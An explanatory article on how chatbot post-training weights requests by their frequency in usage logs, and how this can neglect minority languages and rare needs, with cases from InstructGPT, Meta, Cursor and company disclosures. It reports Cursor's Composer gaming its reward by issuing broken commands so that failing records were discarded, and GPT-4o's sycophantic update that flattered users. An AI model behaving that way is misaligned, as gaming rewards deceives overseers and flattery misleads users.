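# Frequency-weighted post-training and the neglect of rare users' needs

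## What does it mean to weight training by how often requests occur?

Frequency weighting means counting each kind of user request in a chatbot's training or testing in proportion to how often it occurs. Companies that run chatbots store what people ask, and some use those records to decide what the next model trains on. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. When a few kinds of request fill most of the record, they can also supply most of the training material. Speakers of minority languages, specialists and people with unusual but legitimate needs may then get worse answers than everyone else, though it is hard to tell how far this happens and whether the weighting causes it.

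### From pretraining to a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are largely random at first, but later in training it gives high probability to "right", "around" or "back". According to Lambert (2026), *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, where a token is a word or part of one.

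Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert gives an example using Llama 3.1, a large open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into one that answers like this.

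Standard post-training has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes them for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), OpenAI trained the model on about 13,000 requests to reproduce good answers written by hired contractors. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning (RL). The model answered requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

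Developers now repeat these steps in a cycle, updating the preference data and reward models each time, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model. Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) reports that several 2026 developers first train specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then train one general model to match them. When developers choose which specialists to build, they also decide which requests matter.

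### What a usage log holds

A usage log records users' requests, the model's answers and any reactions to them. Companies rarely publish their logs, so researchers rely on public substitutes. For the best known, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats, and released about a million conversations. Each record holds the full text, the time, the model version, the user's country and state, the browser's language settings and a scrambled form of the internet address. A company's own log can also hold ratings. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, the company stores the entire related conversation when a user of its chatbot Claude presses thumbs up or down.

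The number of requests in a log is a poor proxy for the number of people who made them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used a later release of WildChat and treated each scrambled address as one user. It first removed addresses that looked like shared networks. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. Training on the unfiltered log would give them about a fifth of the weight.

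Requests are also concentrated in a few categories. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, help with writing made up 61.9%, and the five most common categories together made up 94.6%. The few common kinds of request are called the head of the distribution, and the many rare kinds, which made up the remaining 5.4% here, are called the tail.

How long the tail looks depends on how finely requests are sorted. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of chatbot conversations, uses 36 subtopics, of which nine each exceed 5% and the rest are smaller, specialised subjects. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examines individual queries in 14.44 million search requests from AI agents, where most distinct queries are rare and a small set repeats often. The choice of categories also matters, since a Welsh speaker's request for help with a letter is common if the developer sorts by task but falls in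 the tail if the developer sorts by language.

### The weighted average

Suppose a developer sorts requests into kinds and scores the answers to each kind from 0 to 100. The frequency-weighted quality of the model is

$$J = \sum_k p_k \, q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$, $q_k$ is the quality of the answers to them, and the shares add up to 1. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the same construction for groups of users, with average error in place of average quality. They point out that a small group contributes little to the average and so tends to end up with higher error. The formula makes the reason visible: one extra point of quality on kind $k$ raises $J$ by exactly $p_k$.

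Now take a model update that helps common requests a little and hurts rare ones a lot.

| Kind of request | Share | Quality before | Quality after | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 90 | 92 | +1.9 |
| Rare | 5% | 60 | 40 | −1.0 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 88.5 | 89.4 | +0.9 |

A developer who looks only at the average would release this update. Quality on the rare requests could have fallen from 60 to 22 before the average stopped rising. If a type of request made up 0.1% of all requests, a drop in its quality from 60 to zero would lower the average by 0.06 points, which few tests could distinguish from noise.

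There is a reasonable case for averaging over requests. If every request matters equally, $J$ is the expected quality of the next answer, and the update adds 190 points of quality and removes 100 for every hundred requests. The disagreement is over whether small gains for many people make up for a large loss to a few. A developer who gave the two kinds of request equal weight would see the score drop from 75 to 66 and would hold the update back.

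The arithmetic doesn't settle whether training on common requests hurts rare ones. It can also help them, as a later section discusses. But a small experiment by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, shows that which model scores better can depend on the weights. They trained a very small model by RL on 4,000 prompts, once with equal shares for four subjects and once with three quarters of the prompts from mathematics. The mathematics-heavy model did about 0.8 points better on mathematics and between 0.9 and 1.8 points worse on the other three subjects. Its average is higher, 43.6 to 43.4, when the subjects are weighted by their shares in its training set, but lower, 46.2 to 46.7, when the five tests are weighted equally. These gaps are small and come from a single very small model, so they illustrate the formula but are weak evidence of an effect.

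### Weighting by decision and by default

A team can choose frequency weighting deliberately, for instance because it wants test scores to predict the average user's satisfaction, or it can adopt it unintentionally. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how post-training improves reasoning, writes the goals of both SFT and RL as plain sums with one term per training example. If 950 of 1,000 examples come from common requests, 950 terms reward the model for handling common requests well. Training on a random draw from the log therefore builds the shares $p_k$ into the training goal.

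Training on both datasets described above worked roughly this way. Ouyang and colleagues write that the RL step in InstructGPT "presents a random user prompt" to the model, and they judged the finished models mainly on prompts from the same source. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the raw WildChat log, keeping its mix of languages and tasks unchanged. The model narrowly beat two other open models of its size on a general test.

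Developers do adjust the raw shares of requests. Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, which reduces the weight of text that people paste in repeatedly, but over 96% of the remaining prompts were in English. OpenAI uses artificially generated examples where data is "sparse or imbalanced".

The number of examples of a task is also only a rough guide to how much that task influences training. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks produce much larger gradients (the adjustments that examples make to the model) than others during RL. This biases training toward those tasks, but the model does not reliably improve more on them.

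### Three meanings of "rare"

Writers on this subject use "rare" for three situations that call for different responses.

A request can be rare because few people ever make it, like a question about how racing pigeons are taxed. The person asking may otherwise be a typical user. Nearly everyone has some needs like this, so a model that handles rare requests badly can disappoint most of its users from time to time.

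A user can be rare because they differ from most others, even if they ask common questions. A blind programmer, for example, may ask a very common coding question but need an answer that works with a screen reader. In a log sorted by topic, that question would be grouped with the most frequent requests, and the average score for coding could be good even if the answer was useless to this person.

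Finally, a large population can be rare in the logs while being common in the world. Spanish accounts for 2.7% of the turns in WildChat and Russian for 11.6%, although far more people speak Spanish. India has over 1.4 billion people but is not among the nine places that sent the most conversations, the last of which is Canada at 1.9%. Here $p_k$ measures who found and used the service rather than who needed it. A later section explains why populations are missing from the logs. Reweighting cannot always correct this. Hashimoto and colleagues note that no algorithm can control the error of a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the sample.

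### Abilities that were never there, and abilities that post-training neglected or damaged

If a chatbot answers badly in Quechua, the pretraining text may have contained too little Quechua for the base model to learn to use it well. Or the base model may have been able to produce decent Quechua, but post-training focused on English and never brought that ability out. Post-training may also have made the model's Quechua worse. Frequency weighting in post-training can explain why an ability was left unused or damaged, but it is a poor explanation for why the base model lacked one, and changing the frequency weights alone is unlikely to supply it.

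Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give this distinction a mathematical form. They separate making behaviour more likely when the base model can already produce it (elicitation) from bringing new behaviour within reach (creation). When training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result of RL is

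$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies what is already there. Say that correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1, so that the multiplier is about 22,000. If the base model answers correctly 1% of the time, the trained model does so more than 99% of the time. If the base model's chance is one in a billion, it rises to about one in 45,000, which is no use to anybody.

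Training is harsher in practice than in the formula, because a model earns no reward for an answer it never tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a model that had to write search queries. Every query was malformed, every attempt failed in the same way, and the reward stayed flat until SFT taught the model the right format. The example also shows that the choice between SFT and RL does not by itself determine whether training elicits an existing ability or creates a new one. Li and Liu stress that SFT can add abilities when its example answers contain information the base model lacked.

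Researchers still dispute how much of a finished model's ability comes from pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much added information an existing model needs to perform strongly on tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph. This favours the elicitation view, which holds that most of the knowledge is already in the model before post-training. Critics cited in the paper reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training. Lambert leans toward the elicitation view but considers it an open question whether large-scale RL teaches new abilities.

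A practical way to check for a particular weakness is to test the model on the same questions before and after post-training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, sort each question into one of four outcomes: right both times, newly right, newly wrong, or wrong both times. An average score combines the newly right and newly wrong answers, so a model that gains twelve answers and loses ten shows only a net gain of two. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting. The clearest losses were on questions about culture and factual knowledge after general instruction training.

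Larger losses can occur. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that after post-training on legal material, an 80-billion-parameter model gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its score for robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. This resembles the pattern in the worked example, although the cause was a specialised training set rather than a log full of common requests.

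Even comparing a model's answers before and after post-training can mislead. Base models often need a carefully built prompt to show what they can do, so a model that answers wrongly before post-training may still have the ability. Harmon and colleagues point out that when an answer becomes wrong after post-training, the knowledge may still be in the model but be harder to draw out. Testing only the finished chatbot is even less informative, since a low score in Quechua could result from scarce training text, neglect during post-training, or damage caused by it.

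## How do usage logs set training priorities?

Request frequency can influence a new model when developers choose training prompts, reward answers like those that users reacted well to, assemble test sets, and decide whether to launch. OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT covers the prompts and tests in detail, and two later papers from Meta cover all four stages. Other large developers disclose that they train on user data but reveal little about how they weight it.

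### Customer prompts in InstructGPT

OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers who used its language models through a commercial programming interface. Contractors wrote the rest, and the mix differed at each step of training.

| Training step | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
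| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The customer log therefore had little influence on the example answers, had a large influence on the reward model, and supplied every prompt in RL. Contractors invented some of their prompts, with instructions to keep the tasks varied. They based others on the uses customers had described when applying for access, which can differ from what those customers later did most.

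"Generation" requests, such as writing an advertisement or a short story, made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, while "Extract" requests, such as pulling every course title out of a table, made up 1.9%. The RL data had similar shares, so it would have contained about 14,200 generation prompts and 590 extraction prompts.

OpenAI removed duplicate prompts and kept only about 200 per organisation, so that the uses would stay diverse. If one organisation had sent 5,000 prompts and another 50, the cap would have cut the first one's share of their combined prompts from 99% to 80%. But one kind of request could still dominate if many organisations sent it, as they did with generation requests.

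The data also remained overwhelmingly English. OpenAI's language-identification program classified 96% of it as English, and OpenAI estimated that the true share might be 99% or higher. That leaves at most about 4,400 of some 110,000 prompts, and perhaps fewer than 1,100, for at least 20 other languages.

For their main test, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. This shows whether the model works for new customers, but it is a weaker check on unusual needs, because anything OpenAI's customers rarely asked for would be scarce in both the training set and the test set.

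Ouyang and colleagues had a good reason to follow the log. They also fine-tuned GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT, on two large public collections of language tasks. When contractors compared the models' answers to customers' prompts, they clearly preferred InstructGPT's, and the team concluded that the public collections did not reflect how people use these models. InstructGPT had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same source as its training data. Still, a developer who ignores the log has to guess what users need, and the researchers who built the public collections seem to have guessed badly.

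### From chat traffic to training data at Meta

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company trained 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. After launch, it used prompts from conversations with each version to train the next.

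Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of time periods in which a user engaged with the characters at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. When Meta trained the same model by RL on prompts from the latest version's traffic, depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher than when it used prompts from earlier versions. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep training on recent traffic.

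Meta had too much traffic to train on all of it, so it selected a subset in three steps. Nie and colleagues write that the subset should ideally "proportionally represent the target distribution of user traffic" while also steering the model toward the company's goals.

Meta first filtered out conversations that raised privacy or safety problems. It then used a small model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program grouped prompts with similar embeddings and removed many near-duplicates. Suppose the log contained 10,000 variations on "hi, how are you?" and ten questions about beekeeping. If pruning left 50 greetings and eight beekeeping questions, the ratio of greetings to beekeeping questions would drop from 1,000:1 to about 6:1. This pruning reduces the weight of common requests even if the developer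 only wants to save computing power.

The last step, stratified sampling, could undo that. In this step, a developer sorts examples into groups and draws a chosen number from each. Meta used it to match either the original traffic or targets it had set in advance. If greetings are sampled at their original share of traffic, they will dominate the data again. Nie and colleagues do not specify which features of the data followed traffic and which followed other targets, so the weights could have been nearly proportional to traffic or quite different.

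They do give two numerical rules. At least 10% of the examples had to be the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and no character, however popular, could supply more than 3% of the conversations. The cap on characters has the same limitation as OpenAI's cap on organisations. Fifty romantic characters supplying 1% each would stay within the cap and still fill half of the training set.

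Meta also tracked region and language, the user's purpose, conversation length, and prompt quality and difficulty. For language, the stated aim was "diverse and representative coverage", but Nie and colleagues give no minimum share for any language. These two goals can conflict, since a sample that represents traffic will contain very little of a language that few users write in.

#### Selection after sampling

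Prompts that survived these steps could still be dropped from the SFT data. Meta generated several answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best one only if its score passed a threshold, so a prompt with only poor answers contributed nothing. This rule could remove rare requests that the model handles badly, where it most needs examples, although Nie and colleagues do not report which prompts it removed. In RL, Meta favoured prompts whose answers had low or widely varying scores, which may partly compensate. A later section covers the complications of choosing prompts by difficulty.

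User traffic was also only one of six kinds of data used in SFT. The others included chats by staff and contractors, safety examples, examples of using tools such as image generation, and the data Meta had used to post-train Llama 3.1. Nie and colleagues say they tuned the proportions carefully, but they do not publish them. So even with exact figures for the traffic sample, readers could not work out how much weight a given kind of request had in training.

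The remaining component was data to fix specific failures, such as answering in the wrong language. The model often answered Hindi prompts in English or added unrequested English translations. This was partly because the reward model scored English answers to Hindi prompts higher than Hindi answers, so RL would have reinforced the problem. Meta collected examples of the failure from its traffic, along with extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a deliberately hard test set, the rate of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

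This was a weakness in post-training, and a fairly small amount of targeted work seems to have fixed it. The log helped staff see where the model was failing. But Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and staff would probably have been slower to notice the same failure in a language with a few thousand users.

### Testing on the same traffic

Meta drew its test prompts through the same three steps as its training prompts, but from separate conversations so that the model could not score well by memorising them. Both sets still give each kind of request the same weight, so a kind that is scarce in training is likely to be scarce in the test as well.

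One of Meta's main tests was the win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred the new version's answer to the previous version's. For successful versions, it was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. When Meta released it to a sample of users, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The model had learned to produce answers that scored well with a reward model trained on user traffic, but it had not become more engaging to users. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep the rate near 60% and always below 65%.

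Version 12 shows that a score based on the log's own mix of requests can rise while the product gets worse, and that test prompts from a second source can expose the problem. It is not evidence that a majority of public users gained at the expense of a minority of internal users. The public did not gain, since people who used the new version engaged less. The internal traffic came from staff, outside data vendors and content specialists, who do not represent any neglected group of users.

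Meta also ran standard academic tests, which do not depend on its traffic. On hard mathematics problems, version 7 scored 50.5% and the general-purpose Llama model of the same size scored 68.0%. On basic programming problems, the scores were 66.6% and 86.0%. Meta could accept these losses because few people ask a fictional character for help with mathematics. The losses came from specialising in social chat, but they predate the public launch, so large-scale user traffic cannot have caused them.

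### What users' reactions add

Reactions introduce a second kind of frequency, because people react to some conversations much more than to others. If kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the messages and a fraction $r_k$ of those messages receive a reaction, its share of all reactions is

$$h_k = \frac{p_k \, r_k}{\sum_j p_j \, r_j}$$

Suppose companionship chats make up 10% of messages, and users give a heart to 0.5% of those messages and to about 0.056% of the other 90%. Each group then supplies about half of the hearts. A developer who uses hearts to learn what people like would get half of the evidence from a tenth of the messages.

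In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried training Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, on "Love" reactions. Users could give one by holding a finger on an answer, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with users staying active. When the share of "Love" reactions in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up reactions was associated with 5% higher odds.

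They then built a dataset of a million messages, 10% of which had received a heart (about a hundred times the natural share), and trained a reward model on it to predict which answers would receive one. This reweighting favors a rare reaction rather than a rare need. Hearts were most common on emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them to end a chat on a good note. The reward model then scored answers to prompts from Meta's general traffic.

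Meta combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and trained three models that differed only in the weight on hearts. It then ran an A/B test, a trial that randomly assigns users different versions of a product and compares what they do.

| Model | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
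| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Among the ten most common uses, the rate rose most for role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The model's tone became more cheerful. It also began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because users had often given hearts to farewells in the training data. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear.

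Han and colleagues think some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable when a fixed amount of training has to serve several goals. Their helpfulness figures are averages over many prompts, scored by a reward model trained on annotators' judgments, so they don't show which users got less helpful answers. The loss may have been greatest for people with practical questions, but the experiment didn't test that. It does show that a signal from a thousandth of messages can noticeably change how a chatbot behaves for everyone.

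Nie and colleagues ran into related problems with reactions to Meta's AI characters. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict the reaction by recognising the use instead of judging the answer. They decided not to train on reactions directly in RL and used them only to help rank candidate answers for SFT. A small group of users may also leave too few reactions for a model to learn from, a statistical problem discussed in the next section.

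### Deciding which version to launch

Before releasing a new version of its character model, Meta usually tested it on about 10% of its traffic for a week, with another 10% on the existing version. The choice of metric affects how much each user counts in such a comparison. Breadth counts every user equally, with zero engagement for those who stop using the product. Depth leaves out anyone who did not engage during the week. Han and colleagues calculated hearts per prompt, so someone who sent a hundred prompts counted a hundred times as much as someone who sent one.

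Counting users equally is fairer to people who ask few questions, but breadth is still an average and can hide a large loss for a small group. If 1% of users write in a particular language and an update halves their engagement, breadth falls by only about 0.5%, compared with the 4.47% gain from version 11. Meta could detect such a loss by calculating results for each language, but Nie and colleagues report only overall figures.

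Han and colleagues propose predicting how users will react to a model before any trial. Across ten versions of Meta AI, the average predicted rate of heart reactions on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They suggest using this prediction to block releases that users would like less, as long as separate checks cover helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that using the prediction alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

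OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in reinforcement learning. Before launch, OpenAI's own tests looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway in April 2025 because of the users' response. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

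According to OpenAI, adding the user feedback was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update affected ChatGPT users in general rather than a neglected minority, but it is relevant here because the average reaction of users outweighed a specific objection from people who had examined the model closely. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such objections even when A/B tests look good. A similar rule could protect users with rare needs if at least one tester shares those needs or knows about them.

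A/B tests can also mislead because people change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive language models, points out that a model can raise its average score without answering any prompt better if it leads users to send more of the prompts it already handles well. Conversely, an improvement limited to a few kinds of prompt may not show up if users have not yet discovered it. If a new version were much better at Welsh, for example, Welsh speakers who had given up and switched to English would have little reason to try Welsh again during a one-week trial, so the trial would record almost no benefit.

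### Training on live use in coding tools

Makers of coding tools have done the most to shorten the time between collecting usage logs and updating a model. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on its customers' activity. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current model, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. For Tab, a model that suggests edits as the programmer types, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

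In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These are averages over everyone in the test. Reward signals from live use are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues write that they need large batches of data to make progress. If they use the data as it arrives, a programming language that accounts for a thousandth of the traffic makes up about a thousandth of each batch, which may be too little to improve the model's work in that language. They do not say whether they rebalance the data to prevent this.

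Cursor describes how a decision about which records to keep affected difficult tasks. Composer often has to issue commands to other programs, for example to read a file. At first Cursor discarded every record that contained an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, because the record would be discarded and it would avoid the penalty for failing. This removed the incentive to attempt hard tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

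Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for organisations or types of work whose code "differ[s] from the general distribution". If a group had a separate model trained on its own traffic, its needs would not have to compete with more common ones for weight in training, because needs that are rare overall would be common in the group's own log. A large company could do this more easily than a lone programmer with unusual habits, who would produce too little data to train on.

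### What companies disclose about training on user data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Three large developers acknowledge in these summaries that they use conversations:

- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings.
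- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, covers chats and coding sessions from users who sent feedback or allowed the company to use their data. The company may also use data from its own employees' work with unreleased models.
- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, includes users' chats with Gemini Apps. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists user data among the training material.

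Default settings affect whose conversations are available for training. In mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025), DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI trained on users' inputs by default. OpenAI and Google did too, but excluded business customers. Anthropic, the exception, used chats only if the user opted in or the company had flagged the conversation for a possible breach of its rules. It changed this in September 2025 and may now train on chats unless the user turns the setting off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it examined spread their rules on chat data over many documents.

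According to some of the summaries, companies also try to cover less common material. OpenAI generated artificial examples for scarce languages and subjects, and worked with experienced professionals to create data about their kind of work. Anthropic deliberately includes languages with less material, such as Basque and Breton. These statements cover training as a whole, so they do not show whether either company gives more weight in post-training to requests from groups such as Breton speakers.

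None of the three companies discloses how much of its post-training data comes from users, which languages and tasks that data contains, or how it weights them. Better compliance with the law would not be enough to change this, because the EU's template covers whether a developer used data from user interactions and which services it came from, but not how the data was weighted. The answers developers do give are often vague. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of the summaries by the research group AIAL, grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes wording that leaves readers unsure whether a company took a given step. The phrase "may use" in OpenAI's summary has the same effect.

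A Californian law on training data has not produced more detail. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each published a statement under it without identifying specific datasets. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, Google scored zero for disclosing the sources of its usage data and zero for disclosing the mix of languages and the mix of subjects in its training data. Google argues in the report that detailed information about training data would help attackers tamper with it or extract private information. That argument is plausible for lists of specific sources but less convincing for a figure such as the percentage of post-training prompts in each language, which OpenAI published in part for InstructGPT.

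Outsiders therefore do not know whether any major developer weights requests strictly in proportion to their frequency. InstructGPT did not, because it capped the number of prompts from each organisation. Meta's character model did not either, because it pruned its data and limited popular characters. These adjustments reduce the dominance of individual customers or characters, but they do not guarantee a minimum share for a rare language or task. For current commercial chatbots, outsiders cannot calculate how much a request in Quechua counts in post-training compared with one in English.

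## Whose needs do the logs miss or undercount?

People who have never heard of a chatbot, or who expect a bad answer from it, leave no trace in its usage log however much they need help. Suppose $N_k$ people have need $k$. A fraction $a_k$ of them take it to the chatbot and send $m_k$ requests each on average. The company can use a fraction $c_k$ of those requests, since some users opt out or delete their chats. The number of usable requests is

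$$n_k = N_k \, a_k \, m_k \, c_k$$

Two groups of 100,000 people could have the same need but ask the chatbot about it at different rates. In the first group, 40% ask, 20 times each. In the second, 10% ask, five times each. If the company can use 80% of the requests from both, it ends up with 640,000 from the first group and 40,000 from the second. Frequency weighting would give the first group 16 times as much weight, although the same number of people need help in each. The log contains only $n_k$, so a developer who wants to estimate $N_k$ needs another source for the other three factors, such as surveys that include people who don't use the product.

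### What people ask, and which chatbot they ask

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80%. A news article, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, gives the three shares as 28.3%, 28.1% and 21.3%. Programming had a relatively small share, and OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, calls it a niche activity.

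Programming is one of the main uses of Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study conversations without having staff read them. In a sample of a million conversations, web and mobile app development alone accounted for more than 10%. A programmer's request could therefore be rare in one company's log and common in another's.

People seem to choose a chatbot partly for what it already does well. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. Seeking information made up 63.3% of requests to Perplexity, which works like a search engine, and 34.2% of requests to ChatGPT. Claude had the largest share of technical requests. If people take a need elsewhere because a chatbot handles it badly, the company's log will understate demand for something the company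 should improve.

Finer categories again show a longer tail. Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations, and the others averaged at most about 0.025% each, or one conversation in 4,000.

### Local needs inside global categories

Broad categories can make very different populations look alike. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. Their paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, is separate from the OpenAI study with the same main title. When they applied OpenAI's 24 categories, the results were close to OpenAI's global figures, with practical guidance at 28.8%, seeking information at 22.0% and writing at 21.5%.

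They then had software group similar conversations separately for each country, without fixed categories. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single use in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Current affairs came second in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Health and wellness was the largest group in both India and Brazil, and religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's category of practical guidance doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice, so a developer could match the global share of every category and still have almost no examples of questions about religious practice.

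Pooling countries hides local needs further. Pakistan supplied about 15% of the conversations in this dataset, so its most common use makes up only about 1% of all conversations. That share would be far smaller in a worldwide log.

The participants were active ChatGPT users who do small paid tasks online through a company called Clickworker. Two thirds were men, and many were students. The study left out people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini, and people who don't use AI at all. It can therefore reveal needs that OpenAI's categories hide, but it reveals little about needs that nobody brings to ChatGPT.

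### Do people switch to English or stay away?

The same study offers some evidence on language. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted conversations by whether the user mainly asked for information, wanted a task done, or expressed feelings and thoughts. The table gives the share of each type that was in each country's dominant chat language.

| Country | Dominant language in chats | Share when the user wants a task done | Share when the user expresses feelings or thoughts |
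|---|---|---|---|
| India | English | 88.6% | 68.7% |
| Nigeria | English | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Pakistan | English | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 85.2% | 76.3% |

English is the first language of few people in India, Nigeria or Pakistan. Its dominance there might mean that users have given up using their own languages, but it could also be because job applications and coursework often have to be in English, or because people who find paid work on an international website probably write English more comfortably than most people in their country.

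The differences between the two columns mostly reflect subject matter. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations on the same topic, the typical gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points. The gap stayed large for a few topics. In Nigeria, for example, English accounted for 90.2% of conversations about greetings when the user wanted information or a task done, but only 50.6% when the user was expressing something. At least some people who write to ChatGPT in English evidently use another language when their purpose changes.

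None of this establishes that poor answers drive people to English. A chatbot that often answered Hindi prompts in English, as Meta's did, would give users a reason to switch. To find out whether people switch for such reasons, a researcher could ask them which language they would prefer to use, or improve a chatbot's answers in one language for a random half of that language's speakers and see whether they start writing in it. The second test would still miss people who don't use the chatbot at all.

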